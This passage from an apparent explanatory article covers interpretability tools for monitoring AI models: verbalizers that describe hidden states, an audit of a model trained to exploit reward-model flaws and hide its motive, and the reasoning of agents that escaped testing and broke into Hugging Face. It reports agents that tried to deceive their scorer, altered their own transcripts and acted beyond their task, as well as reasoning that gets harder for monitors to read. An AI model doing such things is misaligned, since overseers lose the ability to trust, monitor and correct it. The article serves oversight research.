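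### Invented details

The descriptions often contain false claims about the text the model has read. For the rhyming couplet, they included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. The Decoder reports that overall, about 64% of claims about general topics were accurate, compared with 24% of claims about specific details such as quotations and numbers. The false claims were usually related to the real subject. For example, when the text was about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the text didn't mention.

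Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that true claims were more likely than false ones to recur at several nearby tokens, and that removing true claims from a description damaged the reconstruction more. Neither pattern is reliable enough to show whether a particular claim is true. The share of the verbalizer's claims that were false stayed about the same throughout training, even though reconstruction improved.

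All of this concerns statements about the text, which anyone can check. An overseer who reads "the assistant plans to delete the backups" can confirm that the conversation mentions backups, but not that the assistant plans to delete them, because the conversation contains no record of its plans. A verbalizer that invents quotations might also invent motives. Because it is a full language model, it can infer things that the hidden state does not contain, which researchers try to prevent by keeping probes simple. It receives only one hidden state, which gives it less information than the whole conversation would, but that may still be enough to suggest a plausible story.

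The team's other accuracy tests don't answer this question. As training went on, the descriptions became better at revealing facts such as a user's occupation, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all these tests. A comparison like the one in the Sokoban forecasts would test whether the descriptions help forecast an agent's later commands better than its text does.

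### Looking for a hidden motive

The descriptions did help in a test where the researchers knew the answer. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's responses during training. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because it had learned from invented documents that reward models give such recipes higher scores. It had also learned to hide its motive. An AI auditor had to find the common reason for dozens of such habits.

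Auditors using the new tool succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data. Without the tool, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability methods. The tool mainly helped them connect a habit they had already seen with the motive behind it, and did not significantly increase the number of habits they found.

The result also depended on which layer the researchers read. Descriptions from just before the middle of the network mentioned flaws in reward models, while those from two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual habits but not the motive behind them all. An auditor examining an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to read.

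Reading every token at every layer would take a great deal of compute. At 500 tokens per description, covering a single layer of a 10,000-token transcript takes about five million tokens, and the team considers much longer transcripts impractical. An agent that works for an afternoon can easily exceed that length. Tools that need less compute, such as the Jacobian lens, which lists words instead of writing sentences, may be better suited to continuous monitoring. Based on the earlier false-alarm calculation, most alarms from any tool would probably be false if harmful plans are rare.

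### Reading intentions after an incident

Anthropic has also used interpretability to investigate real incidents. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) cites the company's assessments of several cybersecurity incidents and of one during testing by the UK AI Security Institute. It also mentions, more generally, attacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. The investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

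Lindsey describes this as forensic work, which begins after the model has acted. The hidden states may contain the relevant information earlier. In five transcripts where Opus 4.6 switched languages, its hidden states represented the new language well before the model wrote any of it. A monitor running at the time might have predicted the switch, but the researchers examined those states later, when they already knew what they were trying to explain. Searching for an intention in advance is harder because most of what a model represents never leads to anything harmful. Lindsey says one of the team's aims is to catch misbehaviour as it happens.

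Investigators working backwards from an incident can recover the model's hidden states, apart from small numerical differences, by running the model over the full text again. They don't need a recording of every hidden state, but they do need access to the same model and its weights. The investigators of the largest incident of 2026 did not have that access.

### What the Hugging Face investigators had

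In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some escaped onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report names two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more active research model that the company did not intend to release.

For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an improvised message board. This was too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI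 agents, which were often unreliable.

The text contained much longer plans than anyone has recovered from hidden states. Many agents had received impossible tasks and were looking for ways to deceive the system that scored them. One agent coordinated several lines of work and gave hundreds of assignments to other agents. Some agents joined the attack on Hugging Face after acknowledging in their reasoning that it was outside their task. METR could therefore reconstruct what the agents did and many of their reasons.

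The transcripts were not entirely trustworthy. The agents believed the scorer would read them, so they researched ways to alter them. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful alterations, all small. Outsiders also see only a selection of the evidence. OpenAI allowed METR to publish thirty pieces of verbatim reasoning, but OpenAI's own report contains almost none, as *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* points out.

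Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, found no sign in either report that investigators had examined the models' internals. Henry also quotes METR's statement that its team could not query the main model and that, according to OpenAI, the company's own researchers could not either. Without that access, nobody could rerun the model over the saved text to recover its hidden states.

Failing to monitor what the agents wrote was a more immediate problem than being unable to read their hidden states. On 27 June, OpenAI received an alert about earlier activity by its agents. Staff traced it to agents using the message board, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. The break-in at Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July. In a passage that Henry quotes, the company estimates that its usual monitor of written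 reasoning, which was not running, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI is judging its own product, but the explicit reasoning in METR's report makes the estimate believable. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI now checks its agents' written reasoning, tools and actions more closely.

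### Written reasoning is becoming less informative

Newer models may reveal less in their written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful to a monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

OpenAI's finding is the more direct evidence because it compares how much a monitor can learn from the text of two models. The result for Mythos 5.2 shows that the model can do more work out of sight, but not that it uses this ability to hide anything. If the description of the hidden state is right, the variable in Mythos Preview's code is an example of what a reader of the text could miss. Earlier models showed a simpler problem. The Decoder describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models filled their reasoning with words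 such as "marinade" and "watchers", often in senses that were hard to interpret.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that training a model against a monitor can make the monitor's readings less reliable. Developers could therefore weaken a monitor by accident, which is a reason for caution about monitors of hidden states as well as text.

### Two laboratories change their priorities

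Researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic once hoped to address such problems by understanding a model's entire computation. Both groups now focus more on tools that are useful sooner.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced the change at DeepMind. They wrote that near-complete reverse engineering still seemed far out of reach and that the field's practical successes had come from partial understanding. They also gave a reason that Henry quotes, which is that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours". Those behaviours involve large models acting over long periods in complicated environments.

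Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstructed hidden states, but could not say what a given improvement meant for understanding a model. They learned more from practical tests. For example, they had expected probes built on sparse autoencoder features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but the probes mostly did not. Partly because of this experience, they now recommend choosing a measurable task related to safety and trying simple methods first, such as prompting a model or reading its reasoning. Natural language autoencoders also train on reconstruction, so the auditing test is better evidence of their usefulness than the reconstruction score.

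The DeepMind team's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Henry, the model did not misbehave in any of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but it said it suspected a test in more than 80% of them. When researchers steered its hidden states away from that suspicion, it misbehaved in up to 8% or 9% of cases, depending on the direction they used. Steering in random directions had no such effect. The researchers learned something important about the model's behaviour without tracing a circuit, but they did not read a plan.

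Anthropic's announcement came a year later. Lindsey writes that the interpretability team had long aimed to break models down into understandable components and explain how they work together. Over the previous year, it had moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey attributes the change to the incidents and the decline of written reasoning. The team now concentrates on detecting misbehaviour that models do not put into words and finding its causes, while continuing basic research into how models think and generalise.

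Neither group says that the older programme should end. Nanda and colleagues allow that more ambitious goals might succeed with time and investment, though Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious version "probably dead". One reader of the DeepMind announcement objected that major discoveries often come from curiosity, and that neither Newton nor Darwin could have predicted how their theories would be used. Another replied that most progress comes from modest improvements.

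*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects more specifically that if researchers judge every interpretability method by whether it beats simpler tools on a task, they will keep the methods that score well and drop those that produce understanding. The essay uses natural language autoencoders as an example, because nobody can tell which part of a hidden state led to a description, and the verbalizer may invent the thoughts that an overseer wants to monitor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge both limits and also acknowledge that the tool reveals nothing about the algorithms a model uses.

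Taufeeque and colleagues knew from the Sokoban network's weights not to trust their readouts on large boards. An overseer without that knowledge would lack this warning, and the descriptions of Claude come with no comparable one. But the Sokoban network was tiny, and some of its channels still remained unexplained.

Researchers still disagree about whether the older approach can work on much larger networks. Henry cites a recent essay in which the company Goodfire claims that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Goodfire bases this claim on preliminary audits and one hand-picked part of a trillion-parameter model, and has not yet begun full audits at that scale.
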